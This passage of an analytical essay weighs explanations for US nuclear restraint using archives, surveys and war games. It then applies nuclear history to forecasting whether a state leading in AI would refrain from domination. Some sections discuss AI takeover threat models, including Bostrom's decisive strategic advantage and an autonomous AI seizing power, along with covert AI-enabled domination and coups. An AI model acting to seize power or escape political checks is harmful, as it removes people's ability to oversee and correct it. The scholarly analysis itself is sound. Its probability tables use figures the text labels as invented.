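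They insist on comparing an explanation with named rivals, and illustrate this with a murder case. The police find a suspect's glove at the scene. The glove is strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger, who is unlikely to have had it, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who wanted to frame him. The probability of finding the glove "if he is innocent" is therefore unclear until the other suspects are specified. In the Korean table, the opinion memo has a probability of 0.7 under one rival to the taboo and 0.2 under two others, so a single figure for "no taboo" would hide this difference.

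In discussing Tannenwald's work, Andrew Bennett remarked that deterrence, low utility and the taboo seemed equally plausible at first glance, but he started with 40 percent for the taboo and 60 percent for the other two together. Fairfield and Charman say that he should have given each a third, and they are right that his starting probabilities should be consistent with his remark. In the Korean example, though, giving one explanation a larger starting share matters less than one disputed likelihood, and opinion remains the most probable explanation despite the larger share.

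Fairfield and Charman also recommend a logarithmic scale, like the decibel scale for sound. A ratio of ten to one counts as 10 decibels and a ratio of two to one as about 3, so the researcher adds weights instead of multiplying ratios. When opinion is compared with utility, the Chiefs' memo weighs 3 decibels against opinion, the State Department memo 5.4 in favour, and Ridgway's authority nothing, for a total of 2.4 in favour. After the change from 0.2 to 0.5, the State Department memo weighs only 1.5, and the total becomes 1.5 against. The scale makes it easy to see that the whole comparison depends on two memos that favour opposite explanations. Fairfield and Charman see no need for the named tests described earlier, such as the hoop and the smoking gun, because evidence supports an explanation by degrees.

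### Zaks's criticisms and the reply

The political scientist Sherry Zaks doubts that the method delivers what its supporters promise. In *Updating Bayesian(s)* (Political Analysis, 2021), she objects that it needs mutually exclusive explanations, which social scientists seldom have. In a 2017 article, she had argued that rival explanations can be compatible or even reinforce each other, and that researchers should work out how they are related before deciding what a piece of evidence means. She also objects that the probabilities are arbitrary, so a calculation can make a guess look like a measurement.

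Both criticisms apply to the Korean table. It excluded mixtures by definition, and one arbitrary figure reversed the result.

Bennett, Charman and Fairfield answered her in the same journal, in *Understanding Bayesianism* (2022). On exclusiveness, they say that only the hypotheses, not the causes within them, have to exclude one another. Fairfield and Charman had given the example in 2017 of a president who may break his election promises because he thinks it best for the voters, because he wants bribes, or both. A researcher can write five hypotheses, running from "mainly the voters" through an equal mixture to "mainly the bribes", and only one of them can be true.

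For Korea, we could add the hypothesis that utility and opinion together stopped Truman, and that neither would have been enough alone. If we give it invented likelihoods of 0.7 for the Chiefs' memo, 0.6 for the opinion memo and 0.3 for Ridgway's authority, and start all five hypotheses at 20 percent, the combined hypothesis leads with 39 percent and opinion alone drops to 26 percent. That seems closer to how the officials reasoned, since the Chiefs cited world opinion and the State Department asked whether the bomb would work.

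The reply therefore meets Zaks's objection in principle, but it is hard to apply. Four causes can combine in 15 ways, counting only which of them contributed. Three pieces of evidence would then require 45 likelihoods instead of the table's twelve, and a historian is unlikely to have separate, well-founded views about all 45. In practice she would choose a handful of combinations, and her choice would influence the answer.

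The two sides disagree less about arbitrary numbers than they seem to. Fairfield and Charman had already written that the figures involve "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". They suggest repeating the calculation with different starting odds, or reporting only the likelihood ratios and letting readers supply their own odds. They value the exercise mainly because it shows where people disagree. Zaks is right that nobody should quote 42 percent as a finding about Truman. But a historian who wrote in ordinary prose that opinion "probably mattered most" would be relying on the same guess about the State Department, and readers would find it harder to spot.

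Historians can check this guess by reading what the State Department wrote before decisions that Truman later approved. In June 1952, for example, American aircraft bombed the power plants on the Yalu with conventional weapons. If officials warned about world opinion before that attack as strongly as they did in the memo of November 1950, such warnings were routine, and 0.5 is a better figure than 0.2. If they wrote little about it, the memo was unusual, and the opinion explanation's lead is justified.

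## Checking the archive against surveys and war games

The archive on Korea can't show which of several changes made Washington more willing to use the bomb by 1953. An experiment can change one thing at a time. The researcher writes a short story about a crisis in versions that differ in a single detail, such as the chance that a nuclear strike will work, and randomly assigns each person one version to read. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups' answers almost certainly comes from that detail.

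The drawback of surveys and war games is that the participants aren't presidents and the crisis isn't real. Most of these studies question the general public. What ordinary people would tolerate matters a great deal to the opinion explanation and to the kind of taboo that other people impose on a leader, but much less to deterrence and utility, which depend on what leaders and generals thought about the enemy and the weapon.

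### Al-Qaeda in Syria and a war with Iran

The best-known early experiment is *Atomic Aversion*, which Press, Sagan and Valentino published in 2013. They gave a representative sample of Americans a mock news story in which the United States could attack an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria with conventional or nuclear weapons. Either strike was expected to kill the same number of civilians. When each had a 90 percent chance of success, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 percent, about half did.

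The three researchers concluded that the public's aversion had few features of a taboo. They are right if a taboo has to be absolute. But about half the respondents still chose the conventional strike when it was half as likely as the nuclear one to stop terrorists from getting a nuclear bomb, which suggests the aversion was not weak. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies. Tannenwald found little of that fear among officials in the early 1950s, so the public's reasons today may differ from the officials' reasons then.

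In 2017 Sagan and Valentino published a second experiment, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, modelled on Truman's choice in 1945. In its scenario, the United States is winning a ground war against Iran, but another 20,000 Americans will die before it wins. The United States could instead bomb an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. About 56 percent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to continuing the ground war, and about 48 percent preferred one that would kill 2 million. About 67 percent preferred a conventional bombing that would kill 100,000.

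The most useful comparison for testing the taboo is between the two strikes that would each kill 100,000 people. Because the death toll is the same, the 11-point gap in support measures aversion to the weapon itself. Raising the nuclear strike's death toll by 1.9 million reduced support by only 8 more points. Roughly six in ten also said they would approve if the president had already ordered the nuclear strike, even the larger one. A president worried about political backlash should care more about this figure, because the backlash would come after the strike.

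When Washington Monthly asked Sagan about North Korea, he said he would not apply the result directly to that case. The magazine pointed out that North Korea could retaliate, and that foreign policy experts would probably speak out as soon as anyone seriously suggested a nuclear strike. In the experiment, the fictional Joint Chiefs gave no advice.

Sagan and Valentino later worked with Janina Dill to survey people in Britain, France and Israel as well as the United States, and found broadly the same pattern. People preferred conventional weapons when other things were equal and accepted nuclear ones that worked better, but their support fell as civilian deaths rose. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found more resistance in Russia, where respondents would not support even a demonstration blast over an unpopulated area. Nobody would have died, so the objection can't have been to killing civilians.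 But the imagined conflict was with NATO, which has three nuclear-armed members, so fear of retaliation explains the answer as well as a taboo does.

### Whether the wording explains the disagreement

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery challenged the Iran result in 2020. They reran the experiment, but also tested what respondents knew about the laws of war and framed the choice in moral and legal terms. They concluded that the rule against targeting civilians significantly restrained American opinion. Sagan and Valentino had concluded that most Americans would set that rule aside to save their own troops.

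The two studies disagree more about civilians than about nuclear weapons. Carpenter and Montgomery's main finding concerns noncombatant immunity, so it is compatible with the small gap between conventional and nuclear bombing in the original experiment and offers little support for the idea of a taboo on the weapon itself.

Much of the disagreement about civilians comes from how survey questions are worded. People give more weight to humanitarian concerns when a survey draws their attention to international law. *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* (Larkin and Goddard 2025) mentions this pattern while arguing that this research has neglected theory. We still don't know which wording to trust, because a reminder about the law may bring out a belief that respondents would act on in a real crisis, or it may just prompt them to give the respectable answer.

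For a past decision, the better survey wording is the one closer to what the leader heard. In February 1953, Eisenhower's council heard about "the moral problem" from Dulles, who wanted to break down the distinction between atomic and other weapons. Neither version of the Iran survey resembles that discussion. A closer version would have an official mention the moral objection and then dismiss it.

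### How troop losses and the list of options change the answers

The most detailed recent experiment uses the same imaginary war. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, surveyed 2,957 American adults online in September and October 2024, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans. They varied the number of American soldiers expected to die in the ground war from 100 to 40,000. One version gave no number and mentioned only political tension and opposition to the war at home. Each respondent chose between continuing the ground war and launching a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians in half the surveys and 2 million in the other half.

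Support for the smaller strike rose from 13.8 percent when the story included no figure for troop deaths to 50 percent when the figure was 40,000. Support for the larger strike rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent. Even when the figure was 100, more than a fifth of respondents chose a nuclear strike.

Slovic and colleagues had said beforehand that such a rise would be evidence against a norm strong enough to be a taboo. It is evidence against an absolute taboo, but not against the kind that Ridgway's orders suggest, which gives way when the stakes are high enough. The design also can't distinguish attitudes toward using nuclear weapons from attitudes toward killing that many people, because nobody had the option of a conventional bombing with the same death toll.

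The percentages themselves are not very stable. Sagan and Valentino found 56 percent support for the smaller strike with 20,000 soldiers at risk, and the newer survey found 50 percent with twice as many. The surveys were done in different years and with different samples. Sagan and Valentino's sample was representative, whereas about 85 percent of the people in the 2024 survey had at least some college education. Neither number is a reliable estimate of American support for nuclear use. The differences between versions of one survey are more reliable, because the same kind of people answered each version.

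Another part of the experiment tested whether people were adding up lives. In both versions the strike saved 8,000 soldiers, but support was higher when it cut expected deaths from 8,000 to zero than when it cut them from 20,000 to 12,000. *Atomic Aversion* describes the public as mainly weighing consequences, but people who simply counted lives saved would have valued both strikes equally.

Later in the survey, every respondent saw both nuclear strikes beside the ground war and chose again.

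| Strike offered at first | Chose it at first | Chose either strike once both were on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 civilian deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| 2 million civilian deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% |

For people who had first seen only the larger strike, adding the smaller one raised support for nuclear use by about 12 points. Of these people, 169 who had wanted to continue the ground war switched to the smaller strike. One of them called it "kind of like a bargain" but hated thinking that way. For people who had first seen the smaller strike, adding the larger one made almost no difference overall, though some of them went back to the ground war after seeing the two death tolls together.

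If a leader seemed willing to consider a small nuclear strike, historians should therefore check what other options were on the list, because an adviser may have made the strike look moderate by putting something far worse beside it. A refusal is also more impressive if the leader turned down a modest option than if the only option was to destroy a city.

Personality made a large difference too. The researchers asked about eight attitudes they considered punitive, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Respondents who held at least five of them were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who held one or none. These attitudes accounted for most of the gap between the parties. Overall, 43.5 percent of Republicans and 20.6 percent of Democrats chose the smaller strike, but among the most punitive respondents the figures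 were 46.9 and 46.7 percent.

If people vary this much, a national average is a poor guide to what any one president felt. That variation may also help explain why advisers with the same information disagreed so strongly about using the bomb in Korea.

### American officials at play

Officials played war games throughout the Cold War. In a political-military game, teams act as governments in an invented crisis and afterwards explain their decisions. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) uses declassified records of these games to study why the players held back. There were 26 games, played between 1958 and 1972, according to *Article Review 120* (Ludvik 2019), a detailed and fairly critical review of the study.

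The games have two advantages over the ordinary archive. First, they could confront officials with the nuclear option even if those officials would never have raised it in office. Second, government reviewers who censored the game records cut real information, such as what a weapon could do, but tended to leave the discussion alone because the decisions were imaginary. Censorship probably biases the minutes of real meetings against talk of targets and retaliation, and that bias should be smaller in the game records.

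Pauly adapted Tannenwald's idea of taboo talk and looked for five kinds of reason in each record. A game could contain several.

| Reason the players gave | Games out of 26 | Explanation it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation or escalation | 12 | Deterrence |
| No military need or benefit | 9 | Utility |
| Damage to reputation | 8 | Opinion, or a taboo held by others |
| Ethics | 3 | Taboo |
| Setting a precedent | 1 | Fear of precedent |

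Ludvik gives the number for ethics as three in one place and two in another, both low. Precedent was the main worry of people who opposed nuclear use in *Atomic Aversion*, but it appears in only one game. The public and the officials may both have been reluctant, but apparently for different reasons.

Deterrence was the only reason for not using nuclear weapons in five games. Military usefulness was the only one in a sixth, SIGMA I-64, which was about Vietnam. Reputation, ethics and precedent never appeared alone, so we can't tell from the games whether any of them would have been enough to stop a strike. Ludvik also complains that the scenarios are hard to judge from the published material. One is labelled only "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO stayed out, the absence of nuclear use would not be puzzling.

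Ludvik considers about a quarter of the coding decisions debatable. In a 1972 game called EPSILON, the players said they saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting, and that nobody could assure them it would not escalate. Pauly counted this as deterrence, although the first remark is about usefulness. The five rows of the table add up to 33, so about eight codings are in doubt, and deterrence's lead of three games over usefulness is not secure. The low position of ethics is safer, because even with all eight doubtful codings it would only reach eleven, and the examples Ludvik disputes aren't about ethics.

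He concludes that there was little sign of a taboo among policymakers. That conclusion depends on whether officials with moral objections would have voiced them, and *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) gives a reason to doubt that they would. This history of the political games that RAND ran in the 1950s finds that players made moral choices without describing them as moral. Many of the people involved had fled or lived through the Second World War, and few treated nuclear war lightly.

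Suppose moral objections mattered in half of the 26 games, and players who had them said so one time in four. Ethics would then appear in about three records (13 × 0.25 = 3.25), which is what Pauly found. It would also appear in three if moral objections mattered in only three games and the players always mentioned them. We can't tell which is true from the count alone. But the players had to explain themselves afterwards, so their silence about ethics is somewhat stronger evidence against a taboo than silence in a meeting where the subject never came up.

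The DETEX game comes closest to an experiment. Its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, but the players still did not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attack. If the designers succeeded in removing most of the risk, deterrence is a poor explanation for the players' reluctance. The players gave a military reason, which they may have believed or, like Dyson's group in 1966, may have chosen to suit their audience.

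### Officials and students in the same decade

Students at Stanford University played similar games in the 1960s, and they were much less cautious than the officials. When respondents to a 2024 survey are more willing to use the bomb than officials in the 1953 archive were, the reason could be the seventy years in between or the difference between officials and everyone else. The students and officials played in the same period, so the gap between them suggests that being an official matters by itself.

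The war games don't show why officials were more careful. Officials knew more about what the weapons did and how a war might spread, and they had spent years among people who treated the nuclear decision as the gravest a government could make. They were also older, and they were playing in front of colleagues whose opinion could affect their careers. Any of these differences could make a person more careful, but only some of them are related to a taboo.

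A researcher would ideally settle this by repeating one game with different players, but games are expensive and most take place only a few times. War on the Rocks lists the usual weaknesses: few runs, players whose backgrounds nobody can control for, and a strong bias toward action that real governments don't have. If players do tend to act too readily, the officials' restraint is more impressive, because the game encouraged them to act.

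Some researchers now run one scenario many times and change a single feature. In one series with 580 players, teams faced a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some teams could hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and some had a vulnerable system of their own. Worry about their own system did not immediately push players to strike first, but confidence that they could hack the enemy's made them more aggressive towards its nuclear forces. These results concern modern technology, so we can learn little from them about Korea. The method could be more useful for history if the designers gave retired officers the military map of 1953, with good targets in some runs and poor ones in others.

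### Decisions that cost the player nothing

Nobody dies in a survey or a war game, which could make participants either more or less willing to use nuclear weapons than they would be in reality. A strike may be easier to choose because the respondent won't have to live with it. Restraint may also be easier, because a respondent who chooses to continue the ground war doesn't have to write to the families of 20,000 soldiers, and an official who plays cautiously in a game doesn't lose a real war. We therefore can't correct the results by assuming that they err in one direction.

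Gelpi and Assaf (2020) make a related complaint that most surveys use invented stories without real political stakes. Before the 2016 presidential election, they ran an experiment using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons, so respondents reacted to a candidate they might soon vote for or against. This makes the politics more realistic, but people may answer based on their opinion of the candidate rather than of nuclear weapons.

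*Politically Unthinkable* (2024) argues that nuclear use happens in strategists' scenarios and not in practice because the scenarios leave out the political difficulty of crossing the nuclear threshold, which is visible in real crises and wars. The Iran surveys also leave out most of this difficulty. Respondents have no allies to consult, no ministers threatening to resign, and no need to worry about what the enemy will do next. When Eisenhower discussed the bomb in 1953, much of the conversation was about the allies and the Soviet air force.

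The best testimony that war games are realistic comes from the Cuban missile crisis. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in some of Thomas Schelling's games only months before, remarked during the crisis that it showed how realistic they were. McGeorge Bundy, who advised Kennedy in the crisis, also played. This is some reason to think that games resemble real discussions among advisers. It is weaker evidence that they resemble the president's own decision, which he makes knowing that the order will be carried out.

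### What leaders believed about opinion

The opinion explanation depends on how leaders expected the public to react. If Eisenhower expected a nuclear strike to cause an outcry, that could have restrained him even if most voters would have approved. Even a perfect survey of American attitudes in 1953 would not settle whether opinion restrained him, and a survey from 2024 is even less direct evidence. Polls from the time are more useful if he saw them, and the briefings and embassy reports he read are better still.

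NSC-68, a secret strategy paper written for Truman in April 1950, two months before the Korean War, contains an official forecast of this kind. It predicted that if the United States attacked the Soviet Union first, Americans would "probably rally" behind the war, although many would doubt that it was just. It predicted that these doubts would be more common abroad, particularly in Western Europe. The State Department's warning about world opinion that November was therefore in line with what officials already thought, and the 1951 poll on Korea supported their forecast about opinion at home.

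American officials in 1950 also expected outrage abroad if they used nuclear weapons. A scholar writing in Lawfare ran survey experiments in the United States and India that varied only which country used the nuclear weapon. Respondents supported nuclear use by an allied or partner country at least as much as use by their own. Between 37 and 54 percent supported use by a foreign country. If the publics of 1950 felt the same way, the officials overestimated the outrage.

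That condition is doubtful, because the Europeans whom those officials worried about expected an atomic war to be fought where they lived, and Americans and Indians today do not. None of the targets in the scenarios had nuclear weapons, so respondents had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation. The result shows that foreign publics are not always more hostile to nuclear use, but it can't show that Attlee's voters would have been untroubled by it in 1950.

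A historian could test the opinion explanation more directly by checking how leaders responded to new evidence about opinion. If Eisenhower's staff showed him that most Americans would accept the bomb and he became more willing to use it, voters had helped hold him back. If he kept citing opinion anyway, he must have meant the opinion of allied governments or been using opinion to cover another reason.

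The experiments weaken one version of the taboo explanation, in which the American public hated the bomb so much that no president could have used it. Support for nuclear use in the surveys is too high for that, and it shifts too easily with the number of soldiers at risk, the chance of success and the options respondents are given. Polls from 1945, 1951 and 2002 point the same way, so differences between today's public and Truman's don't fully explain the results.

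Surveys of the public don't test a leader's own inhibitions. Americans surveyed in 2024 would have given the same answers whether Truman felt no inhibition about using the bomb or would have refused to use it regardless of what voters thought. The likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is therefore 1, meaning the survey doesn't favor either. The war games come closer to testing a leader's inhibitions because the players included people who had advised presidents, but the earliest of Pauly's games took place five years after Truman left office.

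## From nuclear non-use to forecasts of AI restraint

Writers on AI often discuss the years from 1945 to 1949, when the United States alone had the atomic bomb but did not use it to take over the world. They want to know what a state would do with a similar lead in AI. Most reason from the outcome and say little about its cause.

### Different lessons from the same four years

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the American nuclear monopoly as an example in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". According to *Superintelligent takeover*, a Dialogue Review article based on the relevant chapter, the Americans could have threatened the Soviet Union with a nuclear first strike and carried it out if necessary. The mathematician John von Neumann supported such a preventive war, as did the philosopher Bertrand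 Russell at times. The Americans could also have used the monopoly to set up a world government. Washington proposed a milder version in 1946, the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic weapons under an international agency, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

Bostrom is mainly concerned with an AI system that acts for itself. He gives three reasons why people hold back from seizing power, and doubts that they would apply to such a system. People dislike betting everything they have for an even chance of doubling it, their organisations are prone to infiltration and splits, and a nuclear first strike in the 1940s would have killed many people, been very expensive and lost much public support. The first two reasons would still partly apply to a government that controlled a powerful AI, because it would still consist of cautious people who disagree with each other. The third is more likely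 to disappear, because an AI might let a state disarm its rivals without killing anyone.

It is also doubtful that the American lead was decisive. In an online discussion of the chapter, opened by KatjaGrace (2014) in *Superintelligence 7*, one reader suggested that a few bombs on Soviet cities, with more to follow, could have given the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have overrun the rest of Europe. If the second reader is right, American leaders turned down a risky war, and their restraint is weak evidence of how a state that could easily dominate others would behave.

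Later writers draw different lessons for AI from the nuclear era. A post on X, reprinted in Huffman's *The Most Powerful Thing America Ever Did Wasn’t Building the Bomb* (2026), calls American conduct after 1945 an act of restraint without precedent in 5,000 years, and implies that the United States should hold the power that AI will bring. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compares the military advantage of superintelligence to that of nuclear weapons in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, and worries about whether democracies can stay ahead of authoritarian states. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) argues that the arms race that followed the American nuclear monopoly brought the United States closer to destruction than ever before, and urges Washington and Beijing to avoid another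 race. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on what later steadied the Cold War rivalry and recommend making the AI industry more resilient.

Of these four, only the X post treats American restraint as a guide to what a dominant state would do. Huffman comments that past performance is "the way to bet" when there is no other data. Here there is other data, since the same government had just destroyed two cities, and eight years later Eisenhower's council adopted a plan that included atomic attacks on China. Some strategists also expect the winner of an AI race to use its lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" in which the first state to build superintelligence forcibly stops every other AI programme.

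In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the political scientist Sophia Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that critics who list the differences between the two technologies overlook the comparison's uses. The comparison provides concepts for describing rivalry, helps people avoid repeating failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires the technologies to be very similar. That is a good defence of most of the 43 works, but not of forecasts that states will show restraint with AI. Such a forecast is only as good as the match between what restrained states in the nuclear case and what would restrain them with AI.

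### Checking the causes, not the outcome

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel asks how scientists can extrapolate from a case they understand to one they can't fully examine, such as from laboratory animals to people. Aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, causes liver cancer in rats but has little effect on mice. To decide which animal is the better guide to humans, toxicologists compared how the three species break the poison down, and found that humans are more like rats in the steps that matter. In this method, which Steel calls comparative process tracing, the researcher works out the steps that produced the result in the known case, then checks whether the new case matches it at the steps most likely to differ.

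One objection is that someone who already knew how the new case worked would not need the old one. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. He answers that checking a few steps in how the new case works can be enough, especially late steps that any earlier difference would have to affect.

The problem is harder with AI because no state yet has the kind of lead in question, so nobody can observe how such a state makes decisions. But for each explanation of nuclear non-use, we can still ask whether its cause is likely to be present when a state has that lead.

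### No visible line and no Hiroshima

The taboo explanation requires an identifiable act for the taboo to forbid. Everyone can tell whether a nuclear weapon has exploded, so scholars can define non-use narrowly. With AI there may be no such act. A government could use it every day to read intercepted messages, break into foreign networks and influence elections abroad, and each step would look like a small extension of the one before. The bounds calculated earlier from a record of zero uses would then be useless too, because nobody could say what counts as one use or one occasion.

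Even the arrival of superintelligence may be hard to detect. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how the Americans learned of the first Soviet bomb in 1949 from radioactive samples that weather aircraft collected with special paper filters. Some senior officials still refused to believe the result. The article predicts that there will be no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence, and that people may take some time to accept that it exists.

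A taboo may also depend on the memory of a horrific event. Truman spoke of "all those kids" the day after Nagasaki, and Paul's account of the tradition of non-use starts from how horrific the weapon was. In the nuclear case, the horror came first and any taboo followed. If AI repeated that order, the first state to use it to dominate others would do so before a taboo against doing so had formed. Leaders could hold back from using nuclear weapons in later wars, but a state that had already used AI to take control of its rivals might never face the decision again.

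The older norm of respecting sovereignty could provide some of the restraint instead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. They point out that the United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty, for instance in the UN Charter. They suggest writing that principle into model specifications, the documents in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. States have often broken this norm, so it is weaker than a taboo, but it is well known and applies whatever technology a state uses.

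### How useful a lead in AI would be

During the Korean War, American officials doubted that they had enough atomic bombs or good targets for them. A powerful AI would not have those limits. Patell and Guest suggest it might enable new weapons, devastating cyber-attacks and carefully designed influence operations, among other things, though they call these capabilities speculative. If they are right about even some of them, the low utility that restrained American presidents would not restrain a leader with such an AI.

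Dialogue Review goes further and describes a hypothetical state that could safely disarm every other country by flipping a switch, without deaths or physical damage. This would also remove any objection based on killing civilians, much as small, accurate nuclear weapons might.

There are also good reasons to think domination would fail. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, cited by Modern War Institute, argues that broadly useful technologies such as electricity take years or decades to spread through an economy, and that a state's ability to absorb them often matters more than having invented them. Rivals would have those years to catch up. Patell and Guest say it is "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage is possible.

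A leader who gave up on domination because it wouldn't work would be holding back for the same reason the Joint Chiefs did in 1950. So whether the utility explanation predicts restraint with AI depends on what the technology turns out to do, which we can't learn from Korean War documents. Governments may take a while to find out, as they did in Valentine's account of how they searched for uses for nuclear weapons. The Pentagon has begun a similar search, with awards worth up to $200 million to four AI companies, as Patell and Guest report.

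### Retaliation by an enemy who may not know

China and Russia would still have nuclear weapons if the United States took a commanding lead in AI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralise those weapons before their owners noticed and acted, partly because a state can keep its nuclear command system cut off from outside networks. If so, US leaders would fear retaliation more than Truman did, since his enemy had few bombs and little means of delivering them.

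AI might weaken this deterrent by finding submarines and mobile missiles that are now hard to track. The Modern War Institute thinks AI could give just as much help to the side that is hiding, for example with better decoys and false data. The institute expects any advantage to be brief and hard to measure, so a cautious leader would have trouble being sure that a first strike would work.

Rivals might also act before the lead became decisive. Hatz describes a proposal modelled on nuclear deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each country holds back because the other could sabotage its AI projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that this threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to know enough about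 the other's progress to justify starting a war. This objection is strong if the threat is to destroy a whole industry, but weaker if it is to disrupt a few large projects.

All of this assumes that the victim knows what is happening and who is responsible. A nuclear attack is very hard to hide, but a state might use AI to damage a rival's economy or politics for years without giving it a clear reason to retaliate. So deterrence may prevent an open attempt at domination but do little to stop a gradual, secret one.

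### An informed public, at home and abroad

When Truman seemed to be considering using the atomic bomb in November 1950, Attlee went to Washington within days. His visit depended on his having heard about it and on Truman needing British support. A state with a commanding lead in AI might be able to keep its plans from allies, and might care less about losing them. Patell and Guest similarly argue that governments punish broken promises in their later dealings with each other, and that a state that had outgrown the others would have less to fear from such punishment. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit.

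Secrecy could also keep legislators from considering the question. American law normally requires the president to tell the intelligence committees of Congress about a covert action before it begins. Patell and Guest describe exceptions that let a president tell only eight members, or report afterwards "in a timely fashion", a phrase that Congress and the White House have interpreted differently. A covert AI operation could therefore be over before legislators who might object had heard of it.

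A government can use AI to watch its own citizens and perhaps to influence what they think, which has no real nuclear parallel. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns that a group in control of superintelligence could escape political checks altogether, and that this would open several routes to a coup. The opinion explanation assumes that voters and allies can find out what a leader is doing and punish him for it. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI might itself give a leader a way to weaken that restraint.

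### What structured analogies can add

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested a more disciplined way to forecast from past cases in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007). They described eight conflicts to experts and asked which of several decisions the parties would make. Experts who relied on their judgement alone were right 32 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance. Under the structured method, experts listed similar cases, rated how similar each one was, and said which decision each outcome pointed to. The forecasts the researchers derived from those answers were right 46 percent of the time, rising to 60 percent for experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

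A similar forecast for AI would have to consider more cases than the American nuclear monopoly. In a discussion KatjaGrace started, some readers brought up the Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru, where a few hundred men with better technology defeated large empires. Others objected that the Spanish won largely because of disease and local allies. The Spanish did not hold back, so the forecast depends on whether a state with powerful AI would be more like Truman's America or like Cortés. It is best to rate the similarity before thinking about the outcome, for the same reason that a historian should write down predictions before opening the files.

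The accuracy figures don't transfer directly to AI. Green and Armstrong studied familiar kinds of conflict whose outcomes could be checked. Almost nobody alive took part in American nuclear policy in the 1940s, so a forecaster who chose that analogy would lack the direct experience associated with the best results. But the study gives a reason to distrust confident forecasts from a single case, since even the better method was wrong more than half the time.

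### A forecast with invented figures

Suppose we have weighed the evidence on nuclear non-use and given each explanation a probability, or weight. We then ask how likely AI restraint would be if that explanation were the right one. Multiplying the two and adding the results gives a forecast:

chance of AI restraint = sum of (weight of each explanation × chance of AI restraint under it)

All the figures below are invented. As in the calculation for Korea, they assume that exactly one explanation is right.

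| Explanation | Weight | Chance of AI restraint under it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.070 |
| Deterrence | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Opinion | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.100 |
| Taboo | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.045 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.340 |

The utility explanation has a low chance in the third column because a powerful AI might be much more useful than the bomb was. The deterrence explanation has the highest chance because rivals would still have nuclear weapons. The forecast is 34 percent.

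Suppose a historian finds new papers that swap the values for utility and taboo, giving the taboo 0.35 and utility 0.15. This would be a major result in nuclear history, and it would raise the forecast to 36 percent.

Next, suppose we return to the original weights, but engineers convince us that an attempt at domination would probably fail. If we then raise the chance of restraint under the utility explanation from 0.2 to 0.6, the forecast rises to 48 percent.

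Swapping the weights moves 0.20 of probability between two explanations whose chances differ by only 0.1, so the forecast changes by 0.20 × 0.1, or 2 percentage points. Utility has a weight of 0.35, so raising the chance under it by 0.4 changes the forecast by 0.35 × 0.4, or 14 percentage points.

| Change to the original figures | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Weights of utility and taboo swapped | 36% |
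| Chance under utility raised to 0.6 | 48% |
| Utility certain to be the right explanation | 20% |
| Deterrence certain to be the right explanation | 50% |

The last two rows show the most that historical evidence could change the forecast with these figures. Complete certainty about the past would still leave it between 20 and 50 percent, while new judgements about what carries over to AI could move it anywhere from 0 to 100. Historians are unlikely to become that certain, so the swap shows more realistically how much a new archive might change the forecast. With these figures, a forecaster would learn more from studying AI than from reading more about Korea.

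By contrast, the history would matter more than the remaining doubts about AI if we knew fairly well what each explanation implied for AI and the implications were very different. Suppose that an AI disaster had produced strong public revulsion, and that everybody agreed that the chance of restraint was 0.8 under the taboo explanation and only 0.1 under utility. The forecast would be 38 percent with the original weights and 52 percent after the swap. Changing the chance under utility by 0.1 would move the forecast by only 3.5 points.

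Both tables assume that a cause which did not restrain nuclear powers will not restrain an AI power either. This simplifies the arithmetic but is hard to defend, because a state might ignore a taboo and still fear retaliation. Suppose instead that all four causes could operate at once, that the third column gives each one's chance of being enough by itself, and that they were independent. Restraint would then fail only if all four did, with a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 17 percent, so the forecast of restraint would be 83 percent. This is probably too high, since secrecy would weaken deterrence, opinion and taboo together, but the gap between 34 and 83 percent comes entirely from how we combine the causes.

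### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

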